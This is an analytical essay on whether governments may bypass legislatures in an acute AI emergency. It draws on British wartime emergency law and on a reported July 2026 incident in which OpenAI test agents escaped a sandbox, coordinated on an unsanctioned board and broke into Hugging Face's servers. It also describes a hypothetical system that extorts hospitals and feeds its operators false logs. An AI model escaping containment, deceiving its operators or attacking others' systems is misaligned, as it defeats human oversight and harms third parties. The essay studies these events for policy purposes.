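# Emergency powers and democratic legitimacy in an acute AI crisis

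## What an acute AI emergency is and what emergency powers are

The main question in the debate about emergency powers and artificial intelligence (AI) is whether a government could rightly act first and seek consent later if an AI system were causing grave harm or about to. Democracies normally seek consent first. An elected legislature makes law in public, officials act within that law, and courts and elections correct them when they go wrong. This ordinary democratic procedure usually takes months. Most governments also have emergency powers that let officials act before the legislature does in a flood, epidemic or war.

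It is much less clear whether such powers would apply to an AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently act both quickly and legally to cut the electricity to a system they believed had escaped its operator's control. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts to shut it down. An official who thought the courts too slow would have to choose between waiting and breaking the law.

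### Emergencies, slow harms and standing risks

An acute AI emergency is a sudden event, caused or made possible by an AI system, that threatens grave harm within hours to weeks. The time limit matters because a government that has a year can pass a statute. Even a grave danger justifies bypassing the legislature only if the harm is likely to arrive before the legislature could act. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government's readiness, likewise concentrates on "time-sensitive" threats. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) instead uses "emergency" for certain catastrophic outcomes, including an AI that evades its creators' control and gathers resources to copy itself and amass power. That usage has no time limit, so it would also cover a catastrophe that a country has years to prevent.

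People also use "emergency" more loosely. Some mean slow harms, such as job losses that build up over years. Others mean an ongoing risk of disaster, with no sign that one is near. Either may matter more in total than any single emergency, but both leave time for lawmaking.

A speech in the US Senate on 2 December 2026 shows how easily these categories are confused. Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the Vermont senator called AI a national emergency and cited the possible loss of many millions of jobs, which is a slow harm. His remedy was a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The bill had been in committee since September, and he planned to bring it back in January. Under the National Emergencies Act, only the president can formally declare a national emergency, so the speech changed no law and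 was in effect a request for ordinary legislation.

The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* replied that declaring an emergency now could lead the public to ignore a real one, such as a widespread cyberattack. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes most precautionary regulation, but this point does not depend on its wider views. Sanders's side can answer that a standing risk may become acute without warning, and a legislature that waits until then will act too late. This seems a good argument for legislating early, but it is a weaker one for bypassing the legislature, since it assumes there is still time to legislate.

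### Three kinds of acute emergency

An AI system may act outside its operators' control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario far less severe than the end of civilisation. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments from them. It feeds the firm false logs, and the developer that licensed the original model cannot switch it off.

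An attacker may also use AI as a tool, for instance to design a biological weapon or bring down a power grid. A person is then responsible, and ordinary criminal law already forbids the act. Colgan and colleagues treat such misuse as a separate problem because there is someone the authorities can order to stop. This helps less when the attacker is anonymous or abroad, and a government may then turn to the company whose model the attacker is using.

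The theft of a dangerous model is an unusual case because a government may have the most reason to act before any harm has occurred. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so the sites that could host a stolen copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained it. Once copies are running on other people's machines, the developer can no longer shut the model down. Whether a theft counts as acute depends on how soon the thief could do grave harm with the model.

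### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A real incident in the summer of 2026 had many features of lost control. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, ran AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by issuing commands on a computer) in an environment meant to have no internet access, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's August technical report, on 8 July the agents began exploiting a flaw in the internal service that supplied their software packages, which let them reach the internet. They searched for material related to their test on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production servers, using login credentials they found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They went from running code on one machine to having administrative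 access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, including an earlier stage in which the agents moved through other parties' infrastructure. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside inquiry for which OpenAI set the date range, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

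Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how its staff contained the intrusion on the company's systems. They closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose model had attacked it. The staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then switched to a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

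OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Alerts on 19 July led OpenAI staff to their own agents, and the next day they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, and that this was how OpenAI learned it was the source. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure.

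In both companies' accounts, the companies themselves decided what to stop. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents in the same evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised package service offline, patched it, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The public has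 to rely on OpenAI for much of this account, because the outside inquiry did not examine how the company handled the incident.

By the definition above, the intrusion was not an acute emergency. It was sudden and an AI system caused it, but the harm was limited. The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The timing matters more for emergency powers, because OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until a full week after the intrusion ended. During that week, a government that wanted to order the right company to stop would not have known which company to address.

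### Five questions about any emergency power

An emergency power is authority to act, for a limited time and purpose, in ways that ordinary law or procedure would forbid or delay. Five questions describe almost any such power and allow a comparison between one and another:

1. What condition triggers it?
2. Who declares that the condition exists?
3. Who then wields the power?
4. What does it allow?
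5. When and how does it end?

The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an essay from October 2026, notes that legislators wrote many US state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, and that the laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. The governor typically both declares the emergency and uses the powers. Many statutes let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement, and take over private property or direct its use. States differ in how an emergency ends. A Michigan law of 1945 let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, until the state's supreme court struck it down during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pennsylvania's voters decided in 2021 that a declaration should lapse after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. A governor who read "man-made" broadly could try to use these powers on an AI company.

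The trigger looks like the hardest of the five to settle for AI. Cato wants governors to rely on objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved, and does not think a company's internal warning should be enough. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, proposes powers that activate automatically under predefined conditions. Both proposals would make it harder for officials to invent an emergency, but someone still has to establish that the condition has been met, and Chatham House itself observes that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues first entered OpenAI's premises on 29 July, sixteen days after the intrusion ended. An independent finding could have come in time only if the investigators had already had access. Cato says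 that none of its reforms would prevent a governor from responding in the first hours, which seems true only if the governor may act before the finding is made.

The wording of a trigger can also exclude the kind of incident it was meant to cover. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But the news agency Anadolu pointed out that the bill's emergency provisions mostly cover behaviour outside controlled testing, so they might not have applied to the incident that prompted the bill.

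Having one official declare an emergency and another use the emergency powers is a safeguard, because an official who does both judges the need for his or her own power. But the separation also takes time. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that states must know well in advance who will act and with what authority. It gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Someone has to detect the copy, and an agency has to take charge and have the legal power to stop it.

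Emergency powers can range from demanding data to seizing a business. Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses to an escaped system as escalating steps: detecting the problem, revoking the system's credentials, switching off the model, closing the data centre, cutting its network connections and, last, cutting its electricity. Companies control the early steps, so a government acts at that stage mainly by compelling them. Cutting power is the most disruptive and least precise step, and backup generators may keep the system running. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions that the White House had already clamped down on new models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks, so compulsion of AI companies was no longer hypothetical by the time of the bill.

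### Legality and democratic legitimacy

A decision is democratically legitimate when it has a claim to be obeyed because the people bound by it authorised it, can contest it and can reverse it. Authorisation usually comes from an elected legislature. People can contest a decision in court, in the press and at elections, and can reverse it by changing the law or the government. Legality is narrower and concerns only whether valid law permits the act. The two usually go together, but in an emergency a decision can have one without the other.

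Suppose a governor ran an AI company for a year under a statute that was written for floods and allowed endless renewals. A court might find every step legal, but the legislators who passed the statute never considered such a use, and later legislators might have no practical way to end it. The governor's control would be weakly authorised and very hard to reverse.

Suppose that an official cut power to a data centre without legal authority, in the situation that Colgan and colleagues describe. The official announced it the same day, gave the evidence, promised to obey any court order to restore the supply, and asked the legislature to approve or condemn the act. The act would lack the first element of legitimacy, authorisation, but people could still contest it and largely undo it. How much they could undo would depend on what the official did. Servers can be restarted, but an order to delete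 a model's weights might be final, and the harm to a hospital that lost its computers for a day could not be reversed. Some would deny that the act has any legitimacy, arguing that officials who expect forgiveness will break the law more readily. That worry is serious, and being open about the act afterwards does not remove it.

In June, OpenAI decided to let its test continue. Companies do not ordinarily need a public vote to run an experiment. But Hugging Face and its users, who bore the consequences, had no say in the decision and could not contest it because they did not know about it. If no government has authority to intervene in a case like this, the people at risk depend on choices they did not authorise and cannot reverse.

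## Departures from ordinary democratic procedure, from fast-tracked laws to postponed elections

Proposals for emergency authority over AI range from modest to drastic. The public loses far more when a president calls off an election than when a parliament passes a bill in one evening, though both depart from ordinary democratic procedure and critics may accuse either of suspending democracy. The six departures below run roughly from mildest to gravest, judged by how each affects authorisation, contestability and reversibility.

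1. The legislature passes a bill in hours or days. Elected members still authorise the law and can repeal it later. Contestability suffers, because outsiders have no time to object and members barely have time to read the text.
2. The legislature lets ministers make rules that have the force of law. Authorisation becomes thinner, since members approve the power without seeing the rules.
3. The executive acts without legal authority and asks the legislature to approve the act later. Authorisation is missing at the time of the act, and a later refusal may not undo the harm.
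4. The government suspends rights, for example by detaining people without trial or banning publications. Contestability goes, often for the people with most reason to object.
5. The executive governs without the legislature. It gets no fresh authorisation, and no elected body is left to repeal its measures.
6. The authorities postpone an election. Voters lose their main means of reversing everything else, and office-holders stay on after their own authorisation has expired.

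The order is debatable. A person in detention may lose more than a voter whose election comes a month late, and a rule-making power can be broad enough to matter more than anything else on the list. Postponed elections come last because voters who can still remove a government can eventually correct the other departures. But elections alone are a weak protection. Germany's Weimar Republic kept holding them in the early 1930s while presidential decrees largely replaced legislation.

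Britain took several of these steps in the Second World War, including the most serious, postponing elections, and its voters still removed the prime minister in 1945. Its record gives some idea of which safeguards worked.

### The War Book and the Act of August 1939

Britain had been planning its wartime government since 1911. In *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (2026), Paul Mason, an honorary fellow at the University of Exeter, describes the resulting plan, known as the War Book. Each government department had a manual with checklists, staffing rosters and instructions for tasks such as evacuation and rationing. The planners assumed that officials who had never seen the book could use it when the time came, but Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who had worked on it since 1935, recorded that this proved wrong.

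The emergency law that went with these plans reached Parliament on 24 August 1939, ten days before Britain declared war. According to Hansard (1939), the official record of parliamentary debates, the Home Secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, opened the debate at 6.45 in the evening, and the Speaker reported soon after ten o'clock that the bill had become law. Hoare recalled that in 1914 his predecessor had asked for similar powers with only half a sheet of notes and no draft, and that Parliament had then needed about half a dozen bills to fill the gaps. This time the government had a complete text, and Hoare had already discussed it with opposition leaders and the trade unions.

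The *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939* let the government make any regulation that appeared to it "necessary or expedient" for public safety, defence, public order, the war or essential supplies. Regulations could provide for detaining people, taking control of any property, searching any premises, and amending or suspending any Act of Parliament. The Act ruled out military conscription, compulsory labour and courts martial for civilians. In the Lords debate (Hansard, 1939), the Liberal peer Viscount Samuel called the power to override statutes the most drastic part of the bill, and said his party would normally have fought such a measure line by line. He supported it anyway, arguing that democracies elsewhere had fallen partly because they would not give their governments enough power in a crisis.

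Parliament kept two main checks. The Act would expire after a year unless both Houses asked for it to continue, and the government had to lay every regulation before both Houses, either of which could annul it within 28 sitting days. Some members wanted regulations to lapse unless Parliament approved them. Hoare replied that there might be hundreds in a year and that the House could not spend its days voting on them. Treasury orders imposing charges, however, did lapse after 28 days unless the Commons approved them, so a new charge on traders faced a stricter check than a new power of detention.

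MPs also argued over how long the Act should last. Labour wanted six months. The Liberal MP Geoffrey Mander proposed two months unless war broke out, so that Parliament could examine the bill properly once the immediate crisis had passed. His colleague Wilfrid Roberts suspected that the government had had the text ready for some time, and asked why Parliament should not debate it in a calmer period. Hoare thought two months much too short. At the end of the debate, the Commons passed the bill without a vote (Hansard, 1939).

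### How the checks worked during the war

The government issued its first 104 regulations the next day, according to *Safety of the Realm* (1939), a newspaper report from that week. Mason counts 377 by the end of the war, on matters from the price of bacon in Northern Ireland to the death penalty for looting.

The power to annul mattered most in the first autumn of the war. Hansard's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, 1939* records the Liberal MP Dingle Foot moving to annul a set of regulations. Such a motion is called a "prayer", and Foot joked that all the House could now do was "to watch and pray". One of the regulations, 18B, let the Home Secretary detain people without trial. A detainee could take his objection to an advisory committee, but he had no right to know the case against him or to question his accusers, and the Home Secretary could ignore the committee's advice. Another, 39B,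 made it an offence to try to influence public opinion in a way likely to harm the war effort.

His more serious argument was practical. The government had made many mistakes in the first weeks of war, including over evacuation and the requisitioning of hotels, and had corrected them because Parliament, the press and the public complained. A regulation that silenced complaint would have left them in place. The government negotiated with its critics and within weeks issued narrower versions of the regulations, under which the Home Secretary needed "reasonable cause to believe" that a detainee was dangerous. How much that phrase protected detainees depended on the courts.

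The limits in the 1939 Act lasted less than nine months. On 22 May 1940, as German armies advanced through France, Clement Attlee introduced a bill that let the government require all persons to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at its disposal. The Minister of Labour could now direct anyone to any work, which the earlier Act had forbidden, and ministers could take control of businesses and banks. Parliament passed the bill the same day. Members could still object, as Hansard (1940) records. William Gallacher, the only Communist MP, called the bill an attempt by the ruling class to conquer the workers, and David Kirkwood of Labour pressed Attlee to say whether wealth would face the same compulsion as labour. Attlee answered that the power covered all persons and all property, and that either House could still annul the regulations. When another member asked whether the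 government would have all the powers it needed if Parliament could not meet, Attlee said yes. Britain had thus provided in law for governing without a sitting legislature, but Parliament kept meeting throughout the war.

The yearly renewal became a weaker check over time. In July 1942, the minister proposing renewal said that no member would want a long explanation, and the House agreed after a few sentences (Hansard, 1942). Members may simply have thought the need obvious, as it surely was. But when nobody expects the government to lose the vote, it has little reason to narrow its powers.

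### Prolonging Parliament

The House of Commons elected in November 1935 could sit for no more than five years. The *Prolongation of Parliament Act* (1940) extended the limit to six years for that Parliament only, and each further year needed a new Act. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, said in October 1940 that an election would be "exceedingly difficult", though not impossible, because the government had frozen the electoral register, and bombing and war work had moved much of the population (Hansard, 1940). Sir Percy Harris, who represented a small part of east London, said that some of his constituents were now in Wales, Orkney and Iceland.

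Harris supported the bill but saw that it was awkward for Members of Parliament to vote to keep their own seats. The main parties had also agreed not to fight each other at by-elections, so even new members had not won a contested election.

The justification for postponing elections shifted as the war went on. By October 1943 the Conservative MP Beverley Baxter was saying that the real reason for another year's delay was to keep the coalition government together (Hansard 1943). This was a weaker reason than the bombing had been, since elections are how voters decide who governs. It also did not fit Northern Ireland, where, as one member pointed out when Parliament extended the life of the province's own House of Commons in 1942, there was no coalition (Hansard 1942).

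In October 1944 Winston Churchill asked the Commons to extend the life of Parliament for what he expected to be the last time. He said that nobody under 30 had ever voted in a general election and that two or three more years of delay would be "a very serious constitutional lapse" (Hansard, 1944). He tied the next election to Germany's defeat and refused to wait for Japan's, which he thought might take another 18 months. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Britain voted in July while the war with Japan continued. Labour won by a landslide, and Churchill's Conservatives, who had held a majority of more than 100, lost office.

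Voters therefore regained the power to change their government quite quickly, but the controls on daily life lasted longer. After the war the government asked to keep some regulations, including one on travel in and out of the country. One purpose of the travel regulation, according to Hansard's *Emergency Laws (Transitional Provisions)*, was to stop people leaving during a labour shortage, which had little to do with the danger that had justified the power. The *Emergency Laws (Repeal) Act 1959* still preserved some regulations and made new orders under them subject to parliamentary approval or annulment. According to Military Wiki's volunteer-edited page *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, 1939*, the last ones ended on 31 December 1964.

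Britain may also be an unusually favourable case. Mason cites a study of 115 conflicts by Efraim Benmelech and Joao Monteiro, which found that war typically lowers a country's score on a standard index of democracy by 13%, and that the decline can go on for a decade.

### Designing a wartime state in peacetime

According to the University of Exeter's summary of his report, Mason concludes from this history that a liberal democracy must design its wartime "state of exception", the powers and institutions that replace the normal ones, while it is still at peace. Britain is badly placed to do this. It stopped maintaining a War Book in 2004. Under its current emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act of the same year, regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days, which is close to the rule that Hoare rejected in 1939. No government has used those powers, even in the COVID-19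 pandemic. Mason, following the legal scholar Clive Walker, thinks ministers have avoided the Act partly because of its strict controls. If so, a safeguard can be so demanding that governments turn to laws without it.

He wants the government to put as many war powers as possible into a planned Defence Readiness Bill, and the rest into a draft that Parliament could examine as a crisis approached. The case for this seems strong, because legislators can argue about limits when they are not afraid or in a hurry. The events of 1939 support it only in part, since civil servants prepared the emergency powers in peacetime but Parliament had one evening to consider them. Roberts's complaint about the pigeon-hole was that the preparation had been private.

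Mason also doubts that the public would accept such powers as readily today as in 1939. People were more deferential then, and the government had a huge majority and could control the production and distribution of news. Today voters know more about their rights, courts can enforce human-rights law against ministers, and a hostile state could flood social media with AI-generated falsehoods. He asks readers to imagine the Dunkirk evacuation under those conditions. He thinks keeping the internet usable in a major war would require a "benign and reversible" version of the tools that China uses, including bans on encrypted messaging and inspection of internet traffic. Otherwise, a government might have to switch the network off. He would allow such limits only under an Act of Parliament, but his proposals show that powers designed in advance can still be extensive.

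### Elections held and postponed in wartime

Other democracies have held elections during wars. The United States held presidential elections in 1864, during the Civil War, and in 1944. Abraham Lincoln, who had expected to lose in 1864, said afterwards that a rebellion able to force the country to give up an election could claim to have conquered it already. The comparison with Britain is not quite fair, because the Confederate states took no part in 1864 and no enemy was bombing American cities in 1944. Congress also could not have extended the president's term with an ordinary Act, as the British Parliament extended its own, because the US Constitution limits the term to four years.

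Ukraine's situation is closer to Britain's in 1940. Ukrainian law forbids elections under martial law, which has been in force since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. Ukraine therefore did not hold the parliamentary election due in October 2023 or the presidential election due in spring 2024. Russia occupied part of the country, millions of voters had fled their homes, and many others were at the front. These are Morrison's and Harris's reasons in a more severe form, and they seem good. But Ukraine's procedure gives less protection than Britain's did. British MPs had to pass a separate Act for each extra year and defend that delay in its own right. In Ukraine, a vote to extend martial law also delays elections, so members cannot allow elections without ending martial law or changing the rule.

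### What an AI emergency would need

Shutting down a model requires a much smaller departure from ordinary procedure than most of these measures. If a legislature has already given an agency a narrow power to order a shutdown, the only departure is delegation, which regulators rely on every day. If no such power exists, the legislature could pass one quickly, as the British Parliament did in 1939 with a finished text and the agreement of the main parties. Without a finished text, the law would probably come too late, because an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face can spread within hours. An official might then have to order the shutdown first and seek approval afterwards, which is about the largest departure a shutdown could require.

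The power could also be much narrower than Britain's. A minister who can make any regulation that seems expedient can do almost anything, whereas an order to switch off a named system affects its operator and users.

Some AI emergencies would put more pressure on rights. If thieves were spreading copies of a dangerous model, officials might want to search private computers or block websites that hosted it. Tools that filter a network for one file can also filter it for political speech, so these measures would need separate justification and supervision by a judge, which courts can often provide within hours. Detention without trial is much harder to defend, because locking someone up does not stop a model that is already running, and the police can arrest a human attacker under ordinary criminal law.

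A legislature can arrange remote sittings in advance in case a severe cyberattack, or an epidemic that someone used AI to start, prevents it from meeting. Postponing an election would do nothing to stop an AI system, and could be justified only if voting had become impracticable, for example because an attack had destroyed the electoral register. The delay should then last only as long as the repair. A government should not be allowed to postpone an election because of a flood of convincing AI-generated lies, though it may find this reason more tempting. If it were allowed to, it could cancel any vote it expected to lose by claiming that voters were too deceived to choose.

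## The argument that an AI emergency justifies bypassing ordinary procedure

An official who orders a shutdown first and asks the legislature afterwards needs a reason why its consent could wait. The case for doing so rests on six premises:

1. The harm is grave.
2. It will come before the legislature can decide.
3. The government has a measure available that would reduce the harm.
4. Nothing milder would do.
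5. The emergency will end.
6. The legislature or the courts can then take the power back.

Premises 1 to 4 explain why the government must act at once, and premises 5 and 6 explain why the public loses little by letting it. The argument can still hold if one premise is somewhat weak, as long as the others are very strong. For example, people might accept a permanent power if the alternative were extinction.

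### Evidence of grave harm

Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for managing incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Incidents in which people could still regain control resemble disasters for which governments already declare emergencies, such as an attack that disables hospitals for a week. If nobody could regain control, a late response would be useless, so the case for acting early is much stronger. The Hugging Face intrusion did too little damage to meet the first premise.

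Sceptics reply that people have often predicted disasters from new technology. The Cato Institute mentions the fears in 2019 about public access to GPT-2, a language model that now seems basic. Senator Sanders, in the speech that Cato was criticising, said he would rather be safe than sorry. A modest chance of a very large harm is worth some effort to avoid, but this reasoning would justify too much if it were applied to emergency powers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. If that were enough to justify emergency rule, it could start today and last for decades. An emergency power needs evidence about a particular system, which his estimate of a standing risk does not provide.

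Officials also have to use that evidence to convince other people that there is an emergency. *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action* (2015) treats an emergency as a claim that particular people make to audiences, who may accept, ignore or reject it. An audience can judge a flood for itself, but an AI incident is much harder to judge when most of the evidence is in one company's logs.

### How quickly legislatures can act

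Legislatures can act within days in an emergency. Britain's Parliament passed emergency powers legislation in one evening in 1939 and extended it in one day in 1940. In March 1933 the US Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on the day it convened, three days after President Roosevelt closed the banks by proclamation. Congress authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020.

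Broad agreement made this speed possible, and governments usually had a text ready. Ordinary bills take much longer even when members of both parties sponsor them. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, was still in committee on 26 November, 126 days after its introduction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The agents that broke into Hugging Face went from one machine to controlling several clusters in less than 13 hours. A parliament already in session with a finished bill might have voted in that time, but one that needed six days would have been too late. However, while nobody knew whose agents they were, acting faster would not have helped either Congress or a president with unlimited powers.

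The second premise therefore holds only if officials learn enough to act usefully before the harm arrives, and the harm arrives before the legislature can vote. Slow reporting can leave officials no time to act. A column in The Progressive criticizes California for giving companies 15 days to report an AI catastrophe, and calls for shutdown authority "established in advance". A government that first heard of an incident on the fifteenth day would have waited longer for the report than Parliament took to pass the Coronavirus Act.

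Some researchers doubt that loss of control would be sudden. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects it to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. That would give legislators time. But the institute's *Q&A* (2026) on the report uses Ernest Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." The early stage may look harmless, and legislators may start to pay attention only when little time is left. Clear warning thresholds would help, but Somani and colleagues found none for deciding when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

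### Rehearsed rules and executive discretion

In *Thinking in an Emergency*, the American literary scholar Elaine Scarry rejects the idea that speed requires officials to set rules aside. She attacks the assumption that "either one can think or one can act" (quoted in Hadfield's 2011 review of the book). In an interview with David Johnson for the *Boston Review*, she said that governments often falsely claim to have no time for deliberation, and that this claim has seduced people into giving up their part in self-government.

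Scarry's answer is to do much of the thinking beforehand and turn it into habit. A review in The Christian Century describes her example of Switzerland's nuclear shelters, where ordinary people rehearse the tasks they would carry out in an emergency. The United States, by contrast, spent billions of dollars on shelters for the executive branch. Even the president's escape would depend on other drivers pulling over, and Scarry thinks the government cannot rehearse it because a rehearsal would make the unfairness obvious.

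The legal scholar Stephen Holmes (2009) opens *In Case of Emergency* with his daughter in the hospital, in a coma after a fall. Two nurses hurried in to give her blood. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart, then they swapped and read them again. They took precious seconds to do this because people under pressure make fatal mistakes that a simple routine can catch. Nurses also have little time to think in an emergency, so urgency is a reason to follow rules.

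Holmes was writing against lawyers who had defended President George W. Bush's claims to broad powers after the 2001 attacks. He quotes Jide Nzelibe and John Yoo, who argued that the speed and unity of the executive matter more than anything Congress could contribute. Yoo also thought that only the executive could adapt quickly to unforeseen events, and that new laws would make it less flexible. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule warned that too much procedure can be disastrous when time is short. They could add that a government, unlike doctors who treat the same injuries repeatedly, may face a threat for which no tested routine exists.

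This reply is serious, especially for AI, because there have been few incidents to learn from. Holmes accepts that some rules are bad, but he answers that people responding to a new threat still make familiar mistakes, such as fixating on one danger or refusing to admit an error. He also distinguishes urgency from novelty, since a new threat that lasts for years leaves time for consultation. Officials who cannot say in advance what they should do can still settle how they will decide, just as a hospital can require a second opinion before major surgery.

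The July intrusion gives his side some support. Hugging Face's staff contained an unfamiliar attacker with standard steps, whereas OpenAI's staff used their judgement after the first alert in June and let the test continue. A strict rule to stop any run that scanned the network without permission might have prevented the break-in, but it would also halt many harmless tests, and the right rule is easy to choose in hindsight.

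Holmes's argument about rules and discretion counts against improvising powers, but it does not require a legislature to vote during the crisis. It is compatible with quick executive action under a law passed beforehand, since a statute can let an official act within minutes if legislators have already decided when and how the official may do so.

Rehearsals should also include the people whose consent or cooperation the government would need. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers and recommended a response to an AI crisis. Such exercises are useful practice for the executive, but Scarry's point about the shelters suggests that legislators, judges and company engineers need practice too.

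### A danger that people predicted

Critics of the second premise can count the time available from the first warnings rather than from the moment of alarm. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued that a president could reasonably declare a national emergency immediately and take "just enough control" of AI companies. A government that has heard such warnings for years cannot easily claim it had no time to legislate.

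Even if the warnings were general and nobody knew what form the danger would take or when it would come, legislators could have prepared for it, just as they can write a flood law without knowing which river will overflow. Chatham House gives an example from environmental diplomacy. American officials had drafted an amendment on refrigerant gases years before governments were ready to agree to it in 2016, and having the draft made agreement quicker.

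Legislative deadlock is a better reply. In December 2026, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas should go into an AI law. Members disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones and had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee on AI. President Trump resisted anything that might hold back the industry. If a hospital came under attack, it would be harsh to leave its patients unprotected because their representatives could not agree.

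This seems right for a single urgent act. It does not extend much further, because legislatures are deadlocked over many subjects, and a president who could bypass Congress whenever it failed to agree could govern most of the country by decree. The lack of a power can also reflect a decision to withhold it. If members had debated a shutdown power and voted it down, an official who used the next incident to take that power would be overruling them. A president who had blocked a bill granting the power would have an especially weak complaint that Congress had left him without authority.

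An emergency order is not wrong simply because people predicted the danger. A landlord who ignored warnings about faulty wiring should still call the fire brigade when the house burns, and may still have to answer for the wiring. Earlier warnings do, however, weaken the government's excuse for bypassing ordinary procedure, and they give the legislature good reason to attach strict conditions when it later considers the order.

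### Effective measures and milder ones

A shutdown order works best when a model runs in a few places and one company controls them all. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. If someone steals the model, a shutdown order would mainly cut off the developer's lawful customers. A government might still slow the thief by closing the largest sites that could host the stolen copy, but it should be able to explain what it would do with the time it gained.

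An emergency measure can also obstruct the defence against an attack. If a government had responded to the July intrusion by ordering the removal of freely downloadable models from the internet, it might have taken away the tool that Hugging Face's staff were using to analyse the attack.

A request is milder than an order and may be enough, since most companies have their own reasons to stop a system that is attacking strangers. Compulsion becomes necessary if the company refuses, disputes the facts or cannot do what officials ask. Officials can often take several steps at once, by telephoning the company while they prepare an order and find a judge. This weakens the objection, which defenders of quick action may raise, that trying each milder step in turn wastes hours.

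The fourth premise also applies to procedure. Before bypassing the legislature altogether, an official could call its leaders, ask for an emergency session or request a power that lasts three days. An official who ignored these options without good reason would fail the test even if switching off the system was the right decision.

### Emergencies without a clear end

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that American presidents' emergency powers have been limited mostly by the end of the emergencies themselves. He expects AI to change this by strengthening attackers as well as the government, keeping the threat permanently high. In his example, a foreign state uses AI to attack the power grid, and the president orders automated surveillance of network traffic and financial transactions. The crisis ends in 48 hours, but the surveillance stays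 and makes the next emergency response easier to extend.

The danger behind an AI emergency may persist, unlike a flood, which recedes. Copies of a dangerous model can remain on thousands of computers, and other developers can learn to build something similar. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks it is only a matter of time before bad actors and less secure developers have highly capable models.

Time limits on emergency powers are hard to set when the danger may not end. Suppose a government receives special search powers for 30 days after someone steals an AI model. On day 31 the stolen copies still exist. If the powers lapse, the danger is unchanged. If legislators renew them because the danger persists, they will have the same reason to renew them every month after that. A limit of 10 or 90 days would raise the same problem, and a power that lasts "until the danger has passed" might never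 end.

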